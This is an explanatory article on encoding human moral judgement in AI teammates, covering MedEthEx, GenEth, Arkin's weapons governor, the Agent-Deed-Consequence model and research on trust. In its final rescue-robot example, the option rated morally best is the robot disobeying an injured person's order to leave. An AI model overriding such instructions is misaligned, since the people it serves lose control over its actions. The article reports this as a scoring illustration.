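# Encoding human moral judgement in AI teammates and its effect on trust

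## AI teammates, moral judgement and trust

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems work on a shared task, and the AI system makes some of the decisions itself. Such teams have uses in elderly care, medicine, transport, office work and war. Some of the teams' decisions are moral, such as whom to help first, whether to act without someone's consent, and whether to follow an order that will hurt a bystander. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to express human moral judgement in a form that machines can compute, so that the machines handle their share of these decisions acceptably. They have also studied how people respond to such machines, especially whether people trust them.

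### Tools and teammates

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, identify two features that distinguish a team from a person using a tool. One is interdependence, which means that what each member achieves depends on what the others do. The other is life span, since people usually form a team on purpose and keep it going for more than one exchange. A translation program asked for a single sentence is a tool, but a program that shares a month's correspondence with someone is closer to a colleague, because that person has to plan around the letters it has already sent.

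Hughes and Habli consider existing definitions of an AI teammate too abstract to distinguish one from a tool in practice. They sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how each team organised its work and found five main types, which differed enough that they doubt results from one type apply to another. The AI system advised others in 32 of the experiments and managed others in only two. In 18, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. Much of what researchers have learned about AI teammates therefore comes from studying AI advisers, and it may not hold for a system that acts on its own.

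An AI teammate in the full sense is an AI system that shares a task with people and makes some decisions itself. As of late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

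Moral choices arise in the ordinary work of AI teammates. Suppose a care robot lives with an elderly man, shares his care with a visiting nurse and his daughter, and reminds him to take his medicine. One evening he refuses the tablet and asks the robot not to tell his daughter, who would worry. Reporting the refusal would override his wish for privacy, but keeping quiet would deprive the people responsible for his health of information they count on.

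Or suppose a manager asks a software agent with access to the whole office's calendars to move a meeting to Thursday. The agent can only free a slot by cancelling a colleague's hospital appointment, which it can see and has permission to edit. The colleague has not agreed to any of this. Nominally, the first task is a reminder and the second is scheduling, and a designer could write a specification for either without mentioning ethics.

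### Three theories of right and wrong

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or outcome is right or wrong, better or worse. Philosophers disagree about the basis for these verdicts, and three approaches dominate.

Virtue ethics bases moral judgement on character, meaning what an honest, kind or courageous person would do. It offers guidelines more than universal rules. Aristotle, for instance, placed courage between recklessness and cowardice.

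The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* defines deontology (from the Greek word for duty) as a family of theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Under these theories, duties and rights can rule out an act even when it would bring a better total outcome. Some deontologists treat these limits as absolute; Kant held that lying is wrong even to prevent a murder. Others allow breaking a duty when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

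Consequentialism judges an act by its results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, favours whatever produces the most well-being in total, counting everyone affected.

The theories often agree on what to do but differ over why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), somebody clearly needs help. A utilitarian would help because helping maximises well-being, a deontologist because a rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by" requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable. The theories can disagree on what to do in cases like Transplant, where a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Simply counting lives favours the killing, even though it would violate a duty not to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists avoid endorsing the killing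 by holding that people have a duty not to make the world worse but no matching duty to make it better.

The theories differ less sharply on the care robot's problem. A consequentialist design would weigh the harm of a missed tablet against the man's distress at being reported. A deontological design would check whether he has a right to confidentiality and whether the robot already has a duty to give the nurse a full record. A design based on virtue would need a model of what a kind and honest carer does, which is harder to write down than what the other two designs need.

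### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

A machine can behave acceptably without containing anything like a moral theory. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters their workings. He calls anything whose operation helps or harms people an "ethical impact agent", even a watch that helps its owner keep appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns the pilot that the ground is close.

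An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical information in many situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. A care robot that reports every missed tablet because a programmer wrote that rule is an implicit agent. It would be an explicit agent if it weighed the man's request against the danger of the missed dose.

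Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, since implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones might never exist. He answered the objection that nobody has an algorithm for ethics by arguing that people act ethically without one, and that a machine could use a procedure equivalent to whatever people use. He was more concerned that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, because at the time they coped badly with open, unpredictable surroundings. He also distinguished between whether a machine can make a decision well and whether it should be allowed to make it. For example, a person could reasonably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot might choose it very well.

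Sixteen years later, Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still classed most AI applications, from driverless cars to content filters, as implicit agents because their moral behaviour comes from fixed safety constraints. He described explicit agents as largely a research programme that lacked both a strong formal account of ethics and efficient algorithms for applying one. His assessment fits a content filter better than a language model, which can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma in ordinary words and list the considerations on each side. Such a model counts as an explicit agent only if that discussion steers what it then does.

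Some critics reject the vocabulary of agents and partners. Czyszczoń reports the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that AI systems should remain tools, because calling them moral agents shifts blame away from the people who designed them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, shares the worry about blame but wants people who work with autonomous systems in medicine and war to eventually treat them as collaborators. At first, he wants these people to think of themselves as handlers, like a soldier who handles a dog and answers for what it does. Bryson and Wood both want responsibility to stay with humans, but they disagree about whether the language of teamwork makes that responsibility clearer or hides it.

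### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people conflate trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is an attitude towards someone or something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself, a distinction that *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) applies to AI. A nurse can therefore trust an untrustworthy robot or distrust a trustworthy one. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking a system's advice or handing it a decision.

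Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that attitude and behaviour can differ, since a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions require a known correct answer. The correct reading of a medical scan usually becomes known eventually, but there may be no agreed answer to the robot's choice between privacy and disclosure, which makes over-reliance on moral advice much harder to define.

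Philosophers hold that trust involves more than reliance. In Annette Baier's example, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes up in a discussion of AI, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trust, in Baier's view, is something a person can betray. It is debatable whether anyone can trust a machine in that sense. *Honesty and Its Limits* ties honesty to trust, and argues that honesty applies to AI systems that people treat as apt targets of trust, but not to a system such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI".

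Psychologists have mostly worked with a definition that leaves open whether a machine can be trusted. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The definition covers any party that the truster perceives as acting of its own will, and many people, rightly or wrongly, perceive a talking robot that way.

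Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, which is why nobody wants to bring him bad news. Similarly, a software agent that cancels appointments whenever they block a meeting is consistent, but the people whose appointments it can access have no reason to feel safe.

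### What people look for in a trustworthy partner

Mayer and colleagues traced judgements of trustworthiness to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive. In their example, a mentor helps a protégé although nobody requires or rewards it. Integrity means keeping to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in the eyes of a person who rejects that principle.

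The second half of that definition makes it difficult to encode ethics. A machine could follow its principles consistently and still seem to lack integrity to users who hold different ones. The care robot has several trusters at once, and the man may regard silence as integrity while his daughter may regard disclosure that way.

The three qualities can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have almost nothing but reputation to judge by, and benevolence to matter more as the parties interact. They wrote about people in organisations, but AI researchers adopted the model. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that it was still among the field's established frameworks, but warned that such models may not capture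 newer phenomena such as the one-sided relationships people feel they have with AI systems.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe asking participants to place 62 words on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity to complete a task and trust that it will not put anyone at risk. They expected two groups of words and found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and reliable, while moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups of their own choosing, and benevolence emerged as a fifth cluster, within moral trust.

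The division of trust into two broad components has held up better than the finer division into four dimensions. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, gave 798 participants scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one of the four original dimensions. Each dimension responded to the change, but two components, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere, fitted the overall pattern best. Trust questionnaires built on this work let researchers report the two separately.

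Wood shows why a single score would mislead. A targeting system might very reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without ever accounting for nearby civilians. A system that holds fire more often would look less reliable by that measure but could be more ethical. Wood notes that people tend to judge machines mainly on performance, so users may rate a system highly without ever having considered its ethics.

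### "Not yet computable"

In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Pflanzer and colleagues (2022) connected encoding ethics with the study of trust. They wrote that ethical principles, and the moral theories that justify them, are "not yet computable by machines", so a human must remain "in the loop" to settle the ethical part of a decision. They also conceded that some life-and-death decisions leave no time for meaningful human input. One of their examples is a robot in a collapsed building that can free a survivor only by amputating their legs.

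Pflanzer and colleagues proposed using models of human moral judgement to build ethical guidance functions, the parts of a system that rate or rule out options on moral grounds. One such model is the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which combines evaluations of the agent, the deed and its consequences. They expected the same models to clarify how and why people trust or distrust machines.

Their claim raises the questions of whether anyone can make ethical principles computable and whether people would trust the result. Taken literally, the claim is out of date, since a language model of 2026 will return a verdict on almost any moral question. But a verdict alone does not reveal which principle produced it or guarantee that the system will act on it when editing a calendar or reporting on a patient. Trust is a separate problem, because people may reject sound moral judgement when it comes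 from a machine, or accept poor judgement from a machine that seems sincere.

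## Deciding which moral principles can be computed

Pflanzer and colleagues could have meant any of three things when they called ethical principles "not yet computable". Perhaps nobody can state a principle precisely enough for a program to apply it. Perhaps a program could apply a precise principle but would take too long to reach a verdict. Or perhaps it could reach a verdict in time, but nobody could justify that verdict to the people affected. A procedure can have one of these problems without the others. For example, tossing a coin is precise and quick, but no patient would accept it as a reason for a decision.

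### One patient and three theories

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will probably kill him without it. A health worker can accept his refusal or try again to change his mind. In their view, she should accept it because his decision is fully autonomous. He understands his situation, and neither outside pressure nor something like pain or a passing fear has distorted his choice.

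Utilitarianism seems the easiest moral theory to program, and Anderson and colleagues programmed it in a system called Jeremy. For each action, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person affected (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose the health worker enters "very displeasurable" and "very likely" for accepting the refusal (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6), and "somewhat displeasurable" and "very likely" for another round of persuasion (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8). Jeremy would recommend persuasion, the opposite of the ethicists' answer. Also, because the scale stops at −2, a death counts no more than anything else a user would call very unpleasant.

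The sum is quick to compute for one patient and two actions, but it becomes harder when a system has to choose among combinations of actions. Thirty yes-or-no choices make more than a billion combinations, and each further choice doubles the number. Even with one patient, justifying the decision is a problem. The health worker could show the patient the sum, but the patient never agreed that a religious duty can be measured as an amount of displeasure.

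A deontological rule such as "accept the informed refusal of a competent adult" is quick to check and easy to explain, but somebody has to judge whether the adult is competent and the refusal informed before the program can apply it. Rules can also conflict. If the system has another absolute rule, to do everything possible to prevent avoidable deaths, it cannot satisfy both when such an adult refuses lifesaving help.

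Virtue ethics again does worst on precision. A system trained on the conduct of good nurses might answer at once, but the only reason it could give the patient is that its answer resembles the nurses' own.

Researchers are often vague about which principle they mean. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and found much work that referred to deontology or consequentialism without specifying which kind. They add that a designer has to define welfare, meaning the good that the principle aims at.

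### Programs that ranked duties

Anderson and colleagues abandoned Jeremy's theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, any of which can be overridden by a stronger one. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, but left conflicts between them to intuition. That would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so the team wrote a program, MedEthEx, to learn a ranking of the duties from cases on which ethicists agreed.

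MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user rates how far each action satisfies or violates the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. In the case where the patient refuses an antibiotic, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2 on these duties, in that order, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The program subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. The table gives the differences for its four training cases, and a positive number favours the ethicists' answer.

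| What the patient refuses, and why | Ethicists' answer | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

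No set of positive weights on the duties could reproduce these answers, because harm and benefit together must outweigh autonomy in the chemotherapy case, but autonomy must weigh more than four thirds of the other two combined in the antibiotic case. MedEthEx therefore used inductive logic programming, which looks for general rules that cover every correct answer and no incorrect one. The rules it learned from four cases covered all 18 possible cases of the dilemma. Under these rules, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or forfeit a large benefit.

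The principle is sensible, but the program took its numbers from a health worker who had already decided whether the refusal was fully autonomous, which is arguably the hardest part. It also covered only one dilemma, and the answers used as correct came from two bioethicists' published views and the project's own ethicist.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other domains and let an ethicist build up the list of duties case by case. If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases that the program represents identically, a further feature or a finer scale must distinguish them. In one example, a car that can take over from its driver should do so if the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

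Anderson and Anderson then put 28 dilemmas from four domains to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's on 123 of 140 occasions (88%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program had trained on 60% of the dilemmas and one of the ethicists, who worked on the project, agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with the program on 95 of 112 answers (85%). They disagreed most about refused treatment, the question MedEthEx had started with. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later moved from giving advice to choosing a robot's actions, using a simulated and a real robot.

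### A governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin started from existing rules. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an "ethical governor" that sits between the part of a military robot that proposes an attack and the part that would carry it out. It takes in the proposed attack, data about the target and surroundings, and a list of prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One prohibition covers targets close to a cultural landmark.

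The governor runs its checks in a fixed order. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition can apply, and at least one obligation to use force must apply. If all three checks pass, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and aiming point most likely to disable the target with the least harm to civilians and property. If a check fails, the robot holds its fire.

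In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a landmark. In another, it approved a strike that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might kill the people in a taxi. It used a table of how much collateral damage to tolerate at each level of military necessity. The designers made up the table's values for the demonstration, while the prohibitions came from law.

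Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot could tell a combatant from a civilian, which they conceded robots could not yet do in most situations. They also thought simple logic was enough because the laws of war state fairly clearly what they require and forbid, whereas health care would need deeper reasoning. Arkin nevertheless told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

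### Can rules capture morality?

Particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality consists of rules. They argue that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse.

GenEth meets part of this objection because a new case can add a new feature. But its rules only set minimum levels for each duty, so satisfying a duty more fully never counts against an action, whereas particularists think it sometimes can. Also, with enough added features, every case looks unique, and the program can match any consistent set of answers to past cases without being any more reliable about the next patient. The best defence of GenEth is that its domains are narrow. When the only question is whether to remind someone about a tablet, preventing harm may well always count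 in favour of an action, and ethicists can keep testing this on new cases.

A designer can also build a system without general rules. Anderson and Anderson describe a neural network by Marcello Guarini that classified acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or not, and a program by Bruce McLaren that found earlier cases and principles relevant to an engineer's dilemma but did not judge the dilemma. Particularism is therefore a stronger objection to stating morality in general rules than to building machines that handle moral cases. Without rules, however, a patient who asks for a reason may get only a precedent, or no reason if the system is a neural network.

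Some utilitarians also object to Ross's approach. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means securing enough of it but not necessarily the most. On this view, the Andersons simply assume that morality needs the exceptions Ross allows.

### The cost of an exact answer

Even a fully stated principle may take too long to apply. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, separate two sources of cost. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups a system tells apart plus the number of links between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it traces consequences. In their simplified model, a system with computing budget *B* has to satisfy

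α*b* + β*b*H^*p* ≤ *B*,

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. A system that considers more people therefore cannot look as far ahead. If *p* is 1 and the cost of representing people is small, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth. Real planning can cost much more, because the number of possible action sequences may grow exponentially with each step.

In Kanwal and colleagues' worked example, a content moderator oversees two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. When the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297). When it looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.581 against −0.715),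 as it does over an unlimited future. A moderator that groups the connector with the extremists makes the wrong choice however far it looks ahead, because it has to treat all three alike. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers, so the example proves that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

They treat moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Utilitarianism uses it to include many people. Deontology saves computation by ruling out options before the search begins, and virtue ethics relies on learned habits and does not look ahead. They describe this mapping as schematic. It is useful to an engineer, but saving computing time is not why a deontologist respects a patient's refusal. The mapping also measures every theory's mistakes against total welfare, which only a consequentialist would accept as the standard.

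People cannot calculate exact answers either, so it would be odd to demand them of machines. Methods that need less computation can approximate an answer, and a system can stop at a deadline and act on the best option it has found. A deadline also helps because no general procedure can tell in advance whether every computation will finish. But the system will sometimes have no verdict when time runs out, so it will need a safe default or a person to call.

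### From what people judge to what is right

In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, Lozano (2026) argues that models of moral judgement, including the ADC model, describe how people judge right and wrong but do not settle how they should. For example, if a survey found that most people would keep pressing the patient to take his antibiotic, it would not follow that the health worker should. Lozano considers such models a necessary first step. To make clinical AI legitimate, he would add open discussion with the people it affects, along with transparency and accountability.

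In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed a different way to close the gap. They adapted reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either when they conflict. MedEthEx had already done this on a small scale with ethicists' judgements. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as logic, formulas or code, and collect judgements from representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on test cases, change whichever they find less defensible, and test again.

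Awad and colleagues illustrate this with the matching of donated kidneys to patients. An algorithm could maximise the number of transplants, but several solutions may achieve the same number while saving different people. Suppose the designers break ties in favour of patients with better general health. When they evaluate the algorithm, they might find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. They would then revise the principle and test it again. They could also correct the public's judgements for ignorance, since most people do not know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is.

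This partly answers the objection, because a principle or a new fact can now overturn survey results. But a coherent view can still be wrong, since a community could bring its principles into perfect agreement with its prejudices. The method also doesn't specify who decides which to revise when principles and survey results conflict. Lozano would let the people affected decide, though this is hard to arrange when a patient is unconscious or a decision is needed within seconds.

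### Whose judgement counts

People disagree about moral questions, and individuals can change their answers from one occasion to the next. Anderson and Anderson therefore limit the machine to areas where ethicists agree. They expect consensus in many areas where autonomous systems are likely to work, partly because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can still show whether they see different features, rate them differently or rank them differently.

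The public may disagree with principles that experts agree on. A German commission set up in 2016 to write principles for driverless cars ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but in a survey that Awad and colleagues cite, the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A carmaker could follow the commission, the public, or an estimate of what the public would think if it were better informed, and that choice is as much political as technical.

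Kanwal and colleagues infer that people who share values can disagree because one considers more people and another traces consequences further. In the content moderation example, both verdicts came from the same measure of welfare and differed only because the moderator looked further ahead in one case. More information or computing power could resolve that kind of dispute, but not one between a doctor and a patient who disagree about whether God forbids medicine.

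### What to encode, what to forbid and what to leave to a person

A designer can encode a way of weighing duties when the decision comes up often, depends on a few features the system can observe, and gets the same answer from most people who have thought about it. Medication reminders are a good candidate, and the ethicists who tested GenEth agreed more clearly about them than about refused treatment. With an explicit principle, the system treats similar patients alike, and a nurse can trace each decision to the cases behind it. The principle fails when a case contains a feature that nobody thought to include.

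Fixed rules suit acts that are seriously wrong in almost all circumstances and easy to recognise, such as hiding a drug in the food of a patient who has refused it. Rules are fast, and people can predict and check their results. But they cannot allow for a rare justified exception, and if they block every option, the system needs a default. Arkin's governor defaults to not firing, which is usually the safer mistake for a weapon, but doing nothing is a much worse default for a care robot whose patient is choking.

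The case for leaving a decision to a person is strongest when informed people disagree or when the answer depends on what someone wants from their life. The philosopher Adela Cortina, whom Lozano quotes, sees a vast difference between using AI to help with such decisions and delegating them to it. Some critics go further and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. But Awad and colleagues note that people overlook relevant factors, get confused when values conflict and are sometimes overcome by emotion. They also warn that relying too much on moral AI could leave people with less practice at moral reasoning.

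A person may also be unavailable or too slow to decide, as in Pflanzer and colleagues' example of a robot in a collapsed building. People can make some of these decisions beforehand, for instance by recording which treatments they would refuse. If a care robot were looking after the patient who refuses his antibiotic, an encoded principle could determine how urgently it calls the doctor, and a fixed rule could stop it from deceiving the patient. The doctor would still have to judge whether the refusal was really the patient's own.

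## Scoring options by agent, deed and consequence

MedEthEx and GenEth relied on ethicists to list the duties at stake in each new domain. In the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, moral judgements depend on the same three factors in every domain: who is acting and with what intentions, what they do, and what happens as a result. The ethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the model in 2014 to explain how people make quick moral judgements. Dubljević and other colleagues have since turned it into a formula that a robot could use to compare its options.

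### Three quick judgements

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, match the agent to virtue ethics, the deed to deontology and the consequence to consequentialism. They suggest that people rate each of the three as good or bad, mostly without noticing, and combine the ratings into a verdict. People thus replace one hard question, whether the whole situation is acceptable, with three easier ones. This would explain why all three theories sound sensible and why each can lead to strange conclusions on its own.

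The verdict is easy when the ratings of agent, deed and consequence agree. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* gives the example of a courageous woman who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, and everyone ends up healthy and happy. *Morality on the road* (2025) gives a harder example, in which a drug dealer carrying illegal goods drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, but the child dies. Here the agent and the consequence are bad, but the deed is good.

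The model's supporters have given two rules for mixed cases. In 2018, Dubljević and colleagues predicted a negative verdict when all three ratings are negative, and thought that two good ratings could outweigh a bad one. In 2022, *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* gave a stricter rule, under which a single negative rating makes the verdict negative. The stricter rule would be awkward for a robot, because in most hard choices every option has something bad about it.

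### Two stories in eight versions

To test the model, Dubljević and colleagues wrote stories in which the agent, the deed and the consequence could each be good or bad, giving eight versions of each story. In one story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her, and he either tells her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lies. Two weeks later, either the suspicion proves false or he is ill and she has the first symptoms.

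In the other story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the passengers and pilot either live or die.

In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online rated all eight versions of the illness story. In the second, 786 people each read one version of each story, so they could not adjust their answers by comparing versions. Both groups rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10. The averages below were calculated from the regression coefficients for the second experiment.

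| Agent | Deed | Consequence | Illness story | Hijack story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Good | Good | Bad | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Good | Bad | Good | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Bad | Good | Good | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Good | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Bad | Good | Bad | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Bad | Bad | Good | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 4.1 |

All three components affected the ratings in both stories, but by different amounts. In the illness story, honesty (deed) raised the rating by 4.2 points on average, loyalty (agent) by 2.1 and a false alarm (consequence) by 1.2. In the hijack story, survival (consequence) raised it by 2.9 points, calming the thief (deed) by 1.5 and a good motive (agent) by 0.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, these effects give weights on agent, deed and consequence of about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.16 for the illness story, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the hijack story. A designer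 who applied the weights from one story to the other would therefore score its options badly.

Neither rule for mixed cases fits these results, at least if the middle of the scale (5.5) separates approval from disapproval. The stricter rule fails because people clearly approved of the loyal, honest husband even when he and his wife were ill. The other rule fails because people disapproved of the loyal husband who lied, even when it was a false alarm. The 2018 paper gives that combination of a good agent, a bad deed and a good outcome as an example of a positive verdict. In the hijack story, the same combination scored 8.3.

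The components also affected one another. When the illness was real, telling the truth added 6.2 points to a loyal husband's score but only 2.8 to a cheating husband's. People seem to treat a person's actions as evidence of his character. In interviews before the experiments, several participants suspected that a loyal man who lied was loyal only because he had never had the chance to cheat.

Participants' age, sex, education and social status made no significant difference. Their moral preferences had some effect, though not always the expected one. In the hijack story, people who favoured consequentialist principles reacted more strongly to the outcome, but so did people who favoured deontological principles.

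The main weakness of the experiments is the choice of stories. Dubljević and colleagues drafted seven and kept two. They dropped one as implausible, two as unclear, and two because participants' ratings of the components did not reliably match the "good" and "bad" labels. This selection is sensible in an experiment, but a robot cannot exclude situations where people disagree about which parts are good.

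### Philosophers at a yellow light

Hijackings are rare, and most decisions on the road are minor. *Morality on the road* surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In the main story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident.

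The agent explained about 15% of the variation in ratings, the deed 12% and the consequence 4%. Caring parents who stopped averaged 7.8 out of 10, abusive parents who stopped 4.7, caring parents who sped up 4.6, and abusive parents who sped up 2.9. Good character and good conduct together therefore raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers' full model explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings of a second story, about driving a cat to the vet. This result was not statistically significant, and they left the story out of their later tests.

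The researchers also used a questionnaire to sort the philosophers into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. They found no significant difference in how the three groups weighed the components. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* quotes Dubljević's conclusion: "That means we can generalize the findings." This conclusion was premature, because only one story had worked and 37 deontologists are too few to reveal a modest difference.

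In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how much each component changed the rating when it was good rather than bad.

| Component | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Deed | −1.4 | +1.7 |
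| Consequence | +2.0 | +0.1 (not significant) |

Only character had a clear effect in the expected direction in both formats. Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules, perhaps because they imagined circumstances that made the violation reasonable. Cecchini and colleagues also showed five traffic stories to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the most consistent effect across the two studies.

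The 2026 results support the earlier finding that ethicists who favour different theories judge alike, this time with three groups of nearly equal size (142 to 149 people in each). But the results make it harder to choose weights. A robot's teammates mostly watch what it does, so weights taken from written stories could be a poor guide to how they will react. The drivers in all these stories were also human, and people tend to judge an accident more harshly when a machine causes it.

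### From judgement to formula

In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Pflanzer and colleagues expressed the model as a weighted average:

M = A·wA + D·wD + C·wC, where wA + wD + wC = 1.

The AI system scores each option from 1 to 5 on agent (A), deed (D) and consequence (C), and the programmer or user sets the weights. The formula combines these into M, the option's overall moral value, also from 1 to 5, and the system chooses the option with the highest M. The formula can only compare options, so another part of the system must generate them.

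Pflanzer and colleagues applied the formula to their example of a robot in a partly collapsed building. The robot finds a conscious person whose leg is stuck under debris and an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. The rest of the building could fall at any moment. The robot does not know that two more people lie deeper in the wreckage.

The robot can amputate the leg without asking and carry both people out. It can ask for consent, amputate, and then obey when the injured person orders it to leave with the two of them. Or it can amputate with consent but disobey the order and keep searching. In the example, the search succeeds and all four people survive, whereas only the first two survive if the robot leaves early.

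The table gives the scores and the resulting values of M. The balanced weights are 0.3 for the agent, 0.3 for the deed and 0.4 for the consequence. The outcome-heavy weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| What the robot does | A | D | C | M, balanced weights | M, outcome-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent and leaves with two people | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Amputates with consent and obeys the order to leave | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
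| Amputates with consent, disobeys and saves four people | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

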